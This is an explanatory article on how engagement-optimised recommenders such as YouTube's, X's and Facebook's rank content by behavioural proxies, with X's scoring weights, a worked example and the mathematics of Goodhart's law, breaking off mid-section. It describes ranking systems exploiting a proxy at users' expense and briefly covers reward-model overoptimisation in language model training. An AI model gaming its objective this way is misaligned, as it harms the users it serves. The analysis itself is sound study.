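# How engagement-optimised recommender systems exploit a proxy at their users' expense

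## Recommenders, proxies and what counts as harm

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each person who uses a service, such as the posts in a social media feed, the next video or the products on a shop's front page. Most large recommender systems rank items by predicted engagement, which means measurable behaviour like clicks, replies, shares, watch time and return visits. The companies that run them treat this behaviour as a sign of what people want. Economists, computer scientists and some of the companies' own engineers have come to doubt this, since people often do things on a screen that they had not planned and would not choose again. A system that learns to show whatever keeps people watching may favour the content that causes this behaviour.

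Suppose a person opens a video app at bedtime to watch one clip and watches forty. The service logs a couple of hours of watch time, and a company that judges its recommender by that measure counts the night as a success, though the person may not. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, through a week of ordinary phone use and heard several stories of this kind. One participant had picked up the phone to relax before sleep and found that "suddenly two hours has passed by". Another had meant to look up something important, but the app opened on short videos. That participant said, "I'm not here for this, but I ended up getting caught in it."

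### Why behaviour stands in for what people want

In 2008 YouTube ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone the same "Trending" page. *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a YouTube post by an engineer who had worked on the software for over a decade, describes what replaced it. The newer system compares each person's viewing habits with those of similar people, so a tennis fan may get jazz videos if other fans of the same tennis videos also watch jazz. Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, gave more detail in an interview that the marketing news site PPC Land covered in September 2026. When a viewer opens the app, the software gathers candidate videos, using the viewer's history, the time of day and the device, and puts them in order.

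To rank candidates, the software needs a score for each one. A well-meaning designer would like the score to measure how much good the video will do this viewer, but nobody has that number. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the general reasons: the true goal may take too long to compute, be hard to describe exactly, or be unknown. Designers therefore optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal.

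Behaviour was the obvious candidate for a proxy, whether as a single measure or as several combined in one ranking formula. Every visitor produces it within seconds without being asked, and YouTube's system learns from more than 80 billion signals a day. Behaviour is also linked to platforms' income. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) notes that video services optimise for long viewing to raise advertising revenue.

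Economics also supplied a justification. Economists distinguish revealed preference, what a person's behaviour suggests they want, from stated preference, what they say they want when asked. They have often trusted revealed preference more, because people have to give something up when they make a choice but not when they answer a question. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, think the problem starts with this trust in behaviour. Their example is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without noticing. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. A guest who had eaten that much salad might have welcomed a refill.

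The argument depends on the host in that story meaning well. A more common explanation for unhappy users is that platforms profit at their expense, for instance by pursuing advertising money. Kleinberg and colleagues instead model a platform that wants only to make its users happy, and show that it can still make them worse off if it assumes that what they do shows what they want. As a remedy, subscription funding might remove a conflict of interest, but a service that inferred its subscribers' wishes from their viewing hours could still make them worse off.

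YouTube's engineers ran into the problem more than once. In 2011 they noticed that clicks were misleading, because a viewer looking for footage of a Wimbledon match might click on several promising thumbnails and find only fans talking about the match in their bedrooms. The company added watch time to the system in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. Watch time was also flawed, because people can spend hours on videos they don't value. The engineer who wrote the post admits to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language or getting better at cooking. The company therefore began surveying viewers as well, asking them to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only viewing that earns four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most viewers don't rate most videos, so a machine-learning model predicts the missing ratings. Viewers' stated preferences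 thus enter the ranking largely as predictions, alongside clicks and watch time, which the company still uses.

YouTube's help pages now list two goals for the system: to help viewers find videos they want to watch, and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. Beaupré told creators that no metric "on its own is a good indicator of value", and that the company looks at whether people come back and feel that the service delivered. But coming back is also a behaviour, and someone who returns every night against their own resolutions adds as much to that figure as someone who is glad to return.

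### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the idea that a good indicator can become unreliable once people steer by it, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting the money in an economy) whose past relationship with national income looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls the episode in a first-person account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018). An oil shock and a burst of inflation could explain some of the damage, but Goodhart was struck that the worst breakdowns involved the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets.

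Goodhart stated what became Goodhart's law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers the following year, identifies Goodhart's "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first to mention it. In its original form, the law holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Goodhart meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and had only limited observation to support it. A later explanation is that a target gives the people whose behaviour it measures a reason to change that behaviour, and gives the authorities a reason to report success.

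Most people know a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities. She was restating a point Keith Hoskin had made the year before. Manheim and Garrabrant come closer to a definition in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018). They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they expect it to matter more as the optimiser becomes more powerful.

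None of these versions implies that optimising the proxy must harm the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang separate a weak form of the law, where pushing the proxy further is useless, from a strong form, where it does damage. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the proxy is wrong by a wide margin, and they cite the recommenders of Facebook, YouTube, Twitter, TikTok and Netflix as a large-scale example of the danger.

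At YouTube, watch time became a target for people as well as for software. Fortune (2019) reported that the company uses its metrics as targets for most business and technical decisions, including how it pays staff and how it builds the recommender. Video makers who depend on recommendations also have reason to maximise watch time. Beaupré's example of how watch time can mislead is a viewer who sits through a video waiting for a payoff that never arrives. A long stay was decent evidence that the viewer liked the video until length was rewarded, after which it may only be evidence that the maker knew how to postpone the ending.

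### Worse off by what standard?

Whether the strong form applies to recommenders depends on what counts as making a user worse off. Researchers use at least three standards. Some measure people's mood during or after use. Others look at considered preference, which is what a person would have chosen in advance or endorses on reflection. Economists often prefer a loss they can measure in money or time.

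These standards can conflict over a single evening. One of Ahmed and colleagues' participants had a deadline "and I just kept scrolling". Suppose that they scrolled for an hour, and that the videos were funny and the work was dreary. Judged by mood, the participant gained an hour of amusement. Judged by considered preference, the hour was a mistake, which the participant may have recognised at the time. Judged by time, the participant spent an hour, and the harm depends on what they would otherwise have done with it. Mood and considered preference can also conflict in the opposite direction. Somebody who reads for an hour about a flood in their home town will probably feel worse for it, but would do it again.

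Regret is the usual measure of considered preference after the fact, since a person who regrets something is comparing it with an alternative they now think better. Ahmed and colleagues asked participants to rate their regret after each of 1,445 social media sessions, and to rate how the session's length compared with what they had intended. The gap between intention and use predicted regret about twice as strongly as length did, with coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36. With both in one model, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18 and the coefficient for the gap barely changed. That fits the researchers' contrast between half an hour catching up with a friend and half an hour of late-night doomscrolling, which a screen-time report treats as the same. The finding needs some caution because participants gave both ratings in the same short survey, and anyone annoyed with themselves at that moment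 might well have marked both high.

Lost time still matters when the amounts are large. Demsas (2025), in *I could watch TikTok for 10 hours a day*, describes nights with a couple of hours' sleep and days when the phone recorded more than ten hours on the app. Kleinberg and colleagues include this kind of loss in their model, where the user gives up whatever they could have gained by leaving each time they view another item. Demsas concedes that such use is far from typical and remains unsure that it is a policy problem.

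Recommenders look most beneficial when the benefit is measured in money. Economists measure a buyer's gain as consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and its price. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) reports that, in a large field experiment, Donnelly and colleagues found substantially higher consumer surplus from personalised rankings than from a uniform list of bestsellers, though some people gained much more than others. The review also cites work by Anwar and Hardt on systems that exploit the gap between what tempts users and what serves them. The two results are compatible because surplus estimates usually rely on revealed preference, inferring what a purchase is worth from what people chose to buy, so an impulse purchase that the buyer later regrets can still count as a gain.

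Asking people whether they are satisfied does not settle everything either. YouTube's engineer points out that a viewer may report being very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, yet the company still does not want to recommend it. Its reason concerns accuracy and other people, rather than the viewer's own judgement of whether the time was well spent.

### From proxy to harm

The case against engagement-optimised recommenders is a causal chain with four steps: a company chooses engagement as its proxy, its engineers optimise the system for that proxy, the system exploits a bias in its users, such as a tendency to continue with whatever comes next, and the users end up worse off. Each step could occur or fail to occur separately, so evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

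The choice of proxy is the easiest to document, because companies have described the proxies they used in the past. Their current proxies are less clear. Beaupré said in an interview that the weight of each signal varies between people and over time for the same person. PPC Land pointed out that the interview came with no supporting data and that the interviewer was a YouTube employee.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates how much engagement Netflix's recommender adds by comparing it with other plausible algorithms. The paper makes no precise claim about consumer welfare. It states that higher retention, meaning that more customers stay with the service, should reflect greater welfare, but its model is about what people choose to watch, and the mechanisms behind those choices can affect welfare differently. For example, a viewer may watch more because the recommender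 found a better film or because it found one that is harder to turn off.

Whether a system exploits a bias therefore depends on how it raises engagement. Beaupré, defending the companies' side, argued that YouTube's recommender had followed demand ("puddles don't cause rain"), since people had begun watching on televisions and wanted longer videos. PPC Land replied that YouTube had also changed its home page in ways that favoured short videos, and that outsiders cannot separate the effects of demand from those of design. Another result YouTube reported is harder for its critics to explain. When it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. If that figure is right, content that looks like bait can lower watch time, and a system that optimised that proxy perfectly would have shown less of it.

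Differences in regret between apps do not show whether recommender algorithms cause it. Ahmed and colleagues found the highest average regret on YouTube (3.8 on a seven-point scale) and TikTok (3.6), and much lower regret on X (2.5) and LinkedIn (1.7). But X and LinkedIn also rank their feeds by algorithm, and people use the four apps for different reasons and in different moods.

Finally, harm can occur without any exploitation by the recommender. The participants in that study most often blamed their regret on sessions they had knowingly begun to avoid some obligation. One used social media to escape from problems, which became a cycle. A chronological feed of friends' posts, or a television, might have served such a person just as well. We can't attribute the lost evening to the ranking without knowing what the same person would have done with a different ranking, or with none.

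## How behaviour becomes a ranking score

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that publishes parts of its recommender's code, so its "For You" feed is the easiest place to trace how a person's behaviour affects the order of posts. Early releases were thin, and according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the code published in January 2026 gave outsiders little help in understanding how the service works. A much fuller release in August 2026 included the numerical weight given to each kind of behaviour.

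### From candidates to a feed

The order of work has changed little since 2023, when Twitter described three stages, quoted in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023): fetch promising tweets from several sources, rank each one with a machine-learning model, and filter out unsuitable ones, such as tweets from blocked accounts. In the 2026 version, a component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the person follows, and another called Phoenix looks for posts from accounts they don't follow. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's blog walkthrough of the August code, puts the pool at a few thousand candidates per request.

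The candidates then go to Phoenix, which is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted it from the language model Grok-1, as PPC Land (2026) reported. For each pairing of a viewer and a post, Phoenix estimates about sixty quantities. Most are probabilities, such as the probability that the viewer will like the post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, mute its author or report it. Others are amounts, such as how many seconds the viewer will spend looking at the post. Every estimate JOPR lists is of something the viewer might do.

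To put the posts in order, the software has to turn sixty predictions into one number. It uses a weighted sum:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of one action, say a like, and w₁ is the weight the company gives to that action. Actions the company wants have positive weights, and actions such as reporting a post have negative ones. If we think of the weights as points, the score is the number of points X would earn on average by showing this post to this person. Phoenix learns the probabilities from data, but the company sets the weights in a file.

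X adjusts the scores before showing any posts. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and a third keeps 43.75 per cent, so that one account can't fill the feed. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75 per cent. The software selects the top 50 posts, runs visibility checks that may remove some, and shows 35. It may also reorder posts after ranking so that advertisements sit next to content that advertisers consider safe.

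The company logs what the viewer does with those posts and uses the log in the next round of training. The log covers only the posts the system showed, not the thousands it left out. Position also skews the log, because people tend to click on whatever is at the top. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem at YouTube. A model trained on such clicks without correction will rate the top video as the best one and put similar videos at the top again. To prevent this, Google's engineers added a separate part to their model to estimate the effect of position and remove it.

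### Two posts under Twitter's 2023 weights

Twitter released an earlier set of weights with its code in 2023. A like counted for 0.5 and a retweet for 1, according to Tweet Hunter, a vendor of tools for X users. Social Media Today lists 13.5 for a reply and another 75 if the tweet's author engaged with that reply. Negative feedback (mutes, blocks and requests to see less) had a weight of −74. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* lists about −369 for a report. These weights had already changed since the first release, in which a reply counted for as much as 27 retweets, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

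Suppose the software is comparing two posts for one viewer, one explaining how to claim a tax refund and the other mocking people from the viewer's home town. The weights in the table are Twitter's, but the probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Useful post: chance | Useful post: points | Infuriating post: chance | Infuriating post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 2% | 0.010 |
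| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.068 | 5% | 0.675 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.1% | 0.075 | 0.5% | 0.375 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.1% | −0.074 | 0.5% | −0.370 |
| Report | −369 | 0% | 0 | 0.01% | −0.037 |
| **Score** | | | **0.139** | | **0.663** |

The infuriating post scores nearly five times as high, although the viewer is five times as likely to like the other post. The difference comes from replies, because the formula gives a reply the same points whether it thanks or insults the author.

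The negative weights could have prevented this. If the chance of negative feedback on the infuriating post were about 1.2 per cent instead of 0.5, the useful post would rank first. An analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University describes the heavy weight on negative feedback as a good thing because it lets people improve their feeds by marking posts they don't want. This only works if people mark those posts, and someone writing an angry reply may not stop to do so.

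### What X has published since

X rebuilt the system around Phoenix and published code for it in January and May 2026, but these versions were mostly demonstrations. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, reported that the working weights came out on 13 August. A like still counted for 0.5 and a repost for 1, while a reply had fallen to 5. Copying a post's link, which often means sending it to someone outside X, counted for 20. "Not interested" had a weight of −43.2, muting the author −58.8 and reporting the post −234.

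Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. Readers soon divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and announced that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code the next day to correct them. On average, a like is more than a thousand times as likely as a report. If a viewer has a 2 per cent chance of liking an ordinary post, that chance adds 0.01 points to the post's score, and the chance of a report subtracts less than 0.005.

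The August weights reverse the order of the two invented posts. If we keep the same probabilities, treat all negative feedback as "not interested" and drop the bonus for replies that the author engages with, the useful post scores 0.05 and the infuriating one 0.03. But X had also begun to favour posts from mutual followers, as *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in July. It raised the weight on replies from 5 to 20 for original posts whose author and viewer follow each other. If both posts come from mutual followers, the infuriating one leads again, by 0.78 to 0.13. As JOPR points out, the change helps only those mutual followers' posts that the viewer is likely to answer.

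The weights have kept changing, and outsiders who follow only one of them can easily get the direction of a change wrong. Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December. Mick says "not interested" now carries a larger penalty, which is true in points. But the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same months, so the penalty shrank relative to a like. One "not interested" offset about 86 likes in August and about 79 in December.

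The December release also included a defence against people who had learned the formula. X's spam checker labels posts that push readers to reply, share or click, and X says a post labelled for pushing replies earns no points for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that the rule was live, because one switch is missing from the public code. The need for such a rule fits Goodhart's law, since once replies helped posts reach more people, a reply became weaker evidence that a post had started a worthwhile conversation.

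Another change rewards behaviour that involves no decision. The Knight Institute's analysis had approved of Twitter's 2023 formula for apparently ignoring whether people paused on a tweet while scrolling, since rewarding pauses would favour "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". The formula did reward opening a conversation and staying for two minutes, but that requires a click. The August 2026 weights give 0.004 points for each predicted second of viewing. Thirty predicted seconds would therefore add 0.12 points, more than twice what a 10 per cent chance of a like adds, though JOPR warns that the scaling inside the model may make such sums misleading. In October Elon Musk announced that X would rely less on likes, reposts and replies, as Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported. The company is developing models that better predict viewing time and whether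 someone finishes reading. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) called the effect on people's feeds uncertain. Finishing a long post is probably better evidence of interest than liking it, but time spent looking at a post may not be.

### How staff choose the weights

Companies usually choose settings such as the weight given to a reply by running an A/B test. They give the new setting to a random sample of users, leave a comparison group on the old one, and see which group does better on a few chosen metrics. If the new setting does better, it becomes the standard that the next proposal has to beat. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, note that platforms use such tests to find the ranking that best retains users. They also cite randomised experiments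 at Twitter in which people spent more time on the service with the ranked timeline than with a chronological feed (later sections cover the ranked timeline's other effects on users).

The metric used to compare settings in a test is also a proxy, and it may matter more than the ranking formula. Suppose a team tries forty settings in a year and keeps the ten that do most to bring people back the next day. The team will have steered the system towards return visits, even if the formula doesn't include them. This can happen without anyone on the team knowing why a setting worked. A two-week test will also miss any regret that takes longer than that to make people leave.

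### Repairs at YouTube and Facebook

YouTube moved from clicks to watch time and then to predicted survey answers, each time replacing or supplementing a proxy that had misled its engineers. Covington, Adams and Sargin of Google explained the watch-time version in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). They trained the ranking model on past occasions when YouTube had shown someone a video. They weighted each clicked video by how long the person watched it and gave each ignored video a weight of one. With this weighting, the odds the model learns roughly equal the expected watch time each time YouTube shows the video.

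Ranking by watch time instead of clicks removes the advantage of a deceptive thumbnail. Suppose YouTube shows a video with a lurid thumbnail 1,000 times and gets 60 clicks, but viewers leave after 30 seconds. A plainer video gets 20 clicks from 1,000 showings, and its viewers stay for five minutes. The lurid video scores three times as high on clicks. The watch-time model divides total seconds watched by the number of showings without a click, which gives 1,800/940, or about 1.9, for the lurid video and 6,000/980, or about 6.1, for the plainer one. However, a video that keeps people watching against their better judgement still ranks as high as before, or higher.

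By 2019, the system that Zhao and colleagues described was predicting both engagement, such as clicks and time watched, and what they called satisfaction, which included likes and ratings. It multiplied these predictions together to produce a score, using weights that staff tuned by hand to do well on both. The satisfaction signals brought the score closer to viewers' own judgements, but staff still had to decide how much satisfaction should count relative to viewing time.

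Facebook's best-known attempt to fix its feed began in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive viewing. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal published the scoring system from internal documents it had obtained. A like earned one point, a reaction such as an angry face or a reshare without comment earned five, and a substantial comment earned thirty. These points were also multiplied according to how close the people involved were. The reasoning was respectable, since researchers had linked passive scrolling to feeling worse and conversation with friends to feeling better. The documents also show that Facebook had a commercial concern, because people had been commenting and posting less during 2017.

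Facebook's own staff found that the repair had gone wrong. Posts that made people angry drew many comments and reshares, and data scientists wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had changed what they posted. One party's team in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80 per cent negative, and blamed the algorithm. The estimate is the party's account of its own behaviour and isn't a controlled comparison, and Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan division had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. But publishers who learn that arguments bring reach have a reason to start them, and these parties said they were doing so.

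Some of the fixes that staff proposed conflicted with the metrics and tests that Facebook used to judge changes to its feed. One was to stop boosting posts that the system expected long chains of people to reshare. Facebook did this for civic and health topics. But according to an internal note from April 2020, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it widely if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, the measure that the company had introduced to correct the feed.

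The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had gradually cut the weight of the angry reaction from five likes to zero. When the weight reached zero in September 2020, the company's data scientists saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and people used Facebook as much as before. YouTube also lost no engagement when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Both companies had been tolerating bad content that they did not need to maintain engagement.

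### How engagement becomes revenue

Advertising brings in over 97 per cent of the revenue of Meta, which owns Facebook. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) calculates a platform's advertising income by multiplying the price advertisers pay, the ad load (how much advertising accompanies a given amount of content), the time each user spends on content, and the number of users. If the other factors stay the same, 10 per cent more time per user brings in 10 per cent more income. A company could also earn more by raising the ad load, unless the extra advertisements drove people away.

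The researchers recruited 1,810 American Facebook users, who installed a browser extension on their desktop computers. The extension recorded their activity for six weeks, then altered the advertising shown to the treatment groups for another six. It cut the ad load by 82 per cent for one group, whose members spent only 6 per cent more time on Facebook and looked at 9 per cent more content. The implied elasticity is below 0.1, which means a 10 per cent rise in advertising would reduce use by less than 1 per cent. A nine-year experiment on Facebook by Brynjolfsson and colleagues had produced a similar figure, 0.094.

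Another group saw the same number of ads as before, but these were ads Facebook had chosen for other people. Clicks on ads fell sharply, and in the long run these users spent 13 per cent less time on the site. The irrelevance of ads apparently put people off more than the number of ads did.

Some people see a higher proportion of ads than others, and so face a higher "attention price", in the researchers' term. Before the experiment changed anything, ads made up about 13 per cent of the items in the average Facebook feed. Lasting differences between individuals accounted for 67 per cent of the daily variation in this proportion, known as ad load. It varied with age, political affiliation and how much of a person's use was on a desktop computer. X and Reddit showed similar patterns, and people with a heavy ad load on one service tended to have a heavy load on the others. In the researchers'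 model, a profit-maximising platform shows more ads to people who are less sensitive to them, and fewer to people whose presence attracts other users. The data are consistent with that, though the differences may also arise because advertisers bid more for some people than for others.

On this evidence, the researchers conclude that the dominance of advertising "does not appear to reflect consumer exploitation". In their simulations, an ad-funded Facebook earns about as much as one that charges a subscription, and its users are better off, because people react much more strongly to a fee than to ads. Hiding the ads did not change how much money people wanted for giving up Facebook for four weeks, so the ads can't have been a great burden.

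The conclusion is narrower than it may seem because the simulations hold the quality of the content constant. The researchers acknowledge other work, including their own, which finds that pursuing engagement can lead platforms to favour toxic posts, but a comparison that keeps the posts the same cannot measure that harm. Their measure of users' benefit also relies on revealed preference, so it cannot distinguish users who enjoy the feed from those who scroll out of habit.

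## When selecting hard on a proxy lowers the goal

A ranking score can track users' welfare well across a whole catalogue and still fail at the top of the list, which is the only part most people see. X shows 35 posts out of a few thousand candidates, or roughly the top 1 per cent. Whether those posts are good choices depends a great deal on how large the score's worst mistakes are, even though such mistakes are rare.

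The mathematics starts from a simple equation:

M = G + ξ

M is the proxy, here the ranking score, and G is the goal, here the item's actual worth to the user. ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy, which covers everything that moves the score without changing that worth. A video with a misleading thumbnail has a positive discrepancy, and a dull but useful guide to tax refunds may have a negative one.

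### Errors that follow a bell curve

Suppose that G and ξ both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose also that they are independent, so that knowing how good an item is gives no clue to its discrepancy. The expected goal value of an item with score m is then

m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so an item that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 2 and an expected discrepancy of 2. Only about one item in 430 scores that high, and the typical one has both a high goal value and a high discrepancy.

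A company that treated the score as a measure of welfare would overestimate the welfare from its best items by a factor of two. It would still be right to show them, because an item scoring 6 has an expected welfare of 3, and expected welfare keeps rising with the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between score and goal among the selected items shrinks towards zero as selection tightens, but very slowly. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this the benign case, since the goal keeps rising even as the score gets worse at telling the top items apart.

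Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption of independence. If the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal with covariance c, the fraction becomes (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2c). They prove that the goal still rises without limit if it varies more than the discrepancy. Otherwise, the fraction can be negative. For example, if the goal has variance 1, the discrepancy has variance 4 and c is −1.5, an item scoring 4 has an expected goal value of −1. In that example, the score and the goal are negatively correlated across the whole catalogue, so anyone who compared them on a random sample would notice, which makes this failure less worrying than those that such a check would miss.

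### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution, or bell curve. Under a normal distribution, values more than six standard deviations above the average are over a million times rarer than values more than three above it. Under a power law, the standard example of a heavy tail, doubling a large value always divides its frequency by the same factor, which can be as small as six.

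Suppose a company ranks 10,000 videos by a score meant to track their quality, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1. For 9,990 of them, the score equals the quality. The other ten are no better or worse than the rest on average, but they get 2 extra points because their titles attract clicks. The correlation between score and quality across the catalogue is 0.98, which would satisfy most engineers. If the company recommends the top 1,000 videos, their average quality is 0.95. The average rises to 0.97 for the top 300, then falls to 0.95 for the top 100. For the top ten it is 0.5, the same as picking at random, because those are the ten videos with the extra points.

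With a true heavy tail the change is more gradual, but the cause is the same. An extremely high score is more likely to come from a single huge discrepancy than from an extraordinary item. The table lists the conditions under which the two papers prove each outcome.

| Goal | Discrepancy | Independent? | Expected goal as selection tightens | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Not required, if the goal varies more | Rises without limit | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
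| Even spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Yes | Rises, then levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | Yes | Rises, then falls back to the catalogue average | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Exponential | Power law, larger for worse items | No | Falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| No lower limit | Heavier tail for worse items | No | Falls without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

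When the goal and the discrepancy are independent and both follow power laws, how well the score tracks the goal among the top items depends on which has the heavier tail. If the goal does, because a few items are extremely valuable, the score becomes an excellent guide at the very top. If the discrepancy has a much heavier tail, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top items, though this can take extreme selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulations, the negative correlation appeared only at about the top one in four million.

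In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found the same division while studying how developers train language models on human ratings. They prove that if the error is independent of the goal and its tail is heavy enough compared with the goal's, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields no gain in the goal. If the error has a light enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, the goal keeps growing. They also sampled scores from models that rate text, and the distributions mostly looked light-tailed. We have no comparable evidence on the shape of the discrepancy in a commercial feed. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that nobody can observe the goal or the discrepancy in real settings, and they call for studies of how common heavy tails are.

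### How good does a proxy have to be?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb: if the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, it can be counter-productive to select a smaller fraction of items than √(1/ρ² − 1). That threshold is about half the catalogue at a correlation of 0.9, and 14 per cent at 0.99. X's feed selects roughly the top 1 per cent, which would be safe under this rule only with a correlation of at least 0.99995, far higher than any measure of human behaviour achieves.

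The figure comes from the case in the table's third row, where the goal is bounded and the discrepancy follows a power law independent of the goal. These assumptions are easy to leave out when repeating the figure. When the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.9 is enough for selection to work well. The top 1 per cent of items by score are then on average 2.4 standard deviations better than the catalogue average, compared with 2.7 for a perfect proxy.

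Even under the power law, going beyond the limit doesn't leave users worse off than a random feed would, provided the discrepancy is independent of the goal. A better item then always has at least as good a chance of reaching the top as a worse one, so the selected items can't be worse on average than the whole catalogue. Tighter selection can still lose some of what looser selection had gained. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong form of Goodhart's law, which sets in when the correlation between proxy and goal among the top items turns negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases where the goal sinks to its minimum, and they class this one as weak.

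### When bad items have the biggest errors

A ranked feed can do worse than a random one only if the large positive discrepancies fall mainly on bad items. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, so the usual summary statistics don't reveal the problem. But the discrepancy has a heavier tail for worse items. As selection tightens, the top of the ranking fills with worse and worse items, and the expected goal falls without limit.

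Majka and El-Mhamdi's example behaves in a similar way, except that lighter tails do more damage, the reverse of the independent case. In their example, the goal can't go below zero, and larger discrepancies go with lower goal values. The expected goal among the selected items shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the cut-off score and b is higher for lighter tails. Doubling the cut-off divides the expected goal by four if b is 3, and by eight if b is 4. Predicting the harm therefore requires knowing which items have the errors as well as how heavy the tail is.

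There is some reason to expect recommenders to make such errors. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that quick, reactive responses are easier to predict than considered ones, so a system trained on behaviour comes to favour content that provokes quick reactions. If that content is also worse for people, the errors fall on the items where they do the most damage. The hypothetical infuriating post that outscored the tax guide under Twitter's 2023 weights is an example. But YouTube's experience with tabloid-style videos suggests that bad content doesn't always have the advantage.

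El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender whose errors come from a feedback loop. Each piece of content is a number, and a user is more satisfied the closer it is to what they currently prefer. That preference drifts towards what they have consumed, which the researchers treat as a simple form of addiction. The designer knows the user's original taste but underestimates the drift. The researchers drew 100,000 candidate algorithms at random and scored each by the designer's measure and by the user's true satisfaction. The two scores had a correlation of 0.8. The best algorithm for the user scored 56,539 on true satisfaction, while the one that came top on the designer's measure scored 986. As the researchers say, such a simple model isn't compelling evidence about real platforms, but it does show that the algorithm with the highest proxy score can be very bad for users even when the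 proxy correlates well with their satisfaction.

### A proxy that leaves something out

In the equation M = G + ξ, the discrepancy ξ is an error in the score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) instead considers a proxy that measures some things perfectly and ignores others. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. A machine is given an objective that covers only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective for as long as it can.

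Their example is a recommender whose designer cares about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

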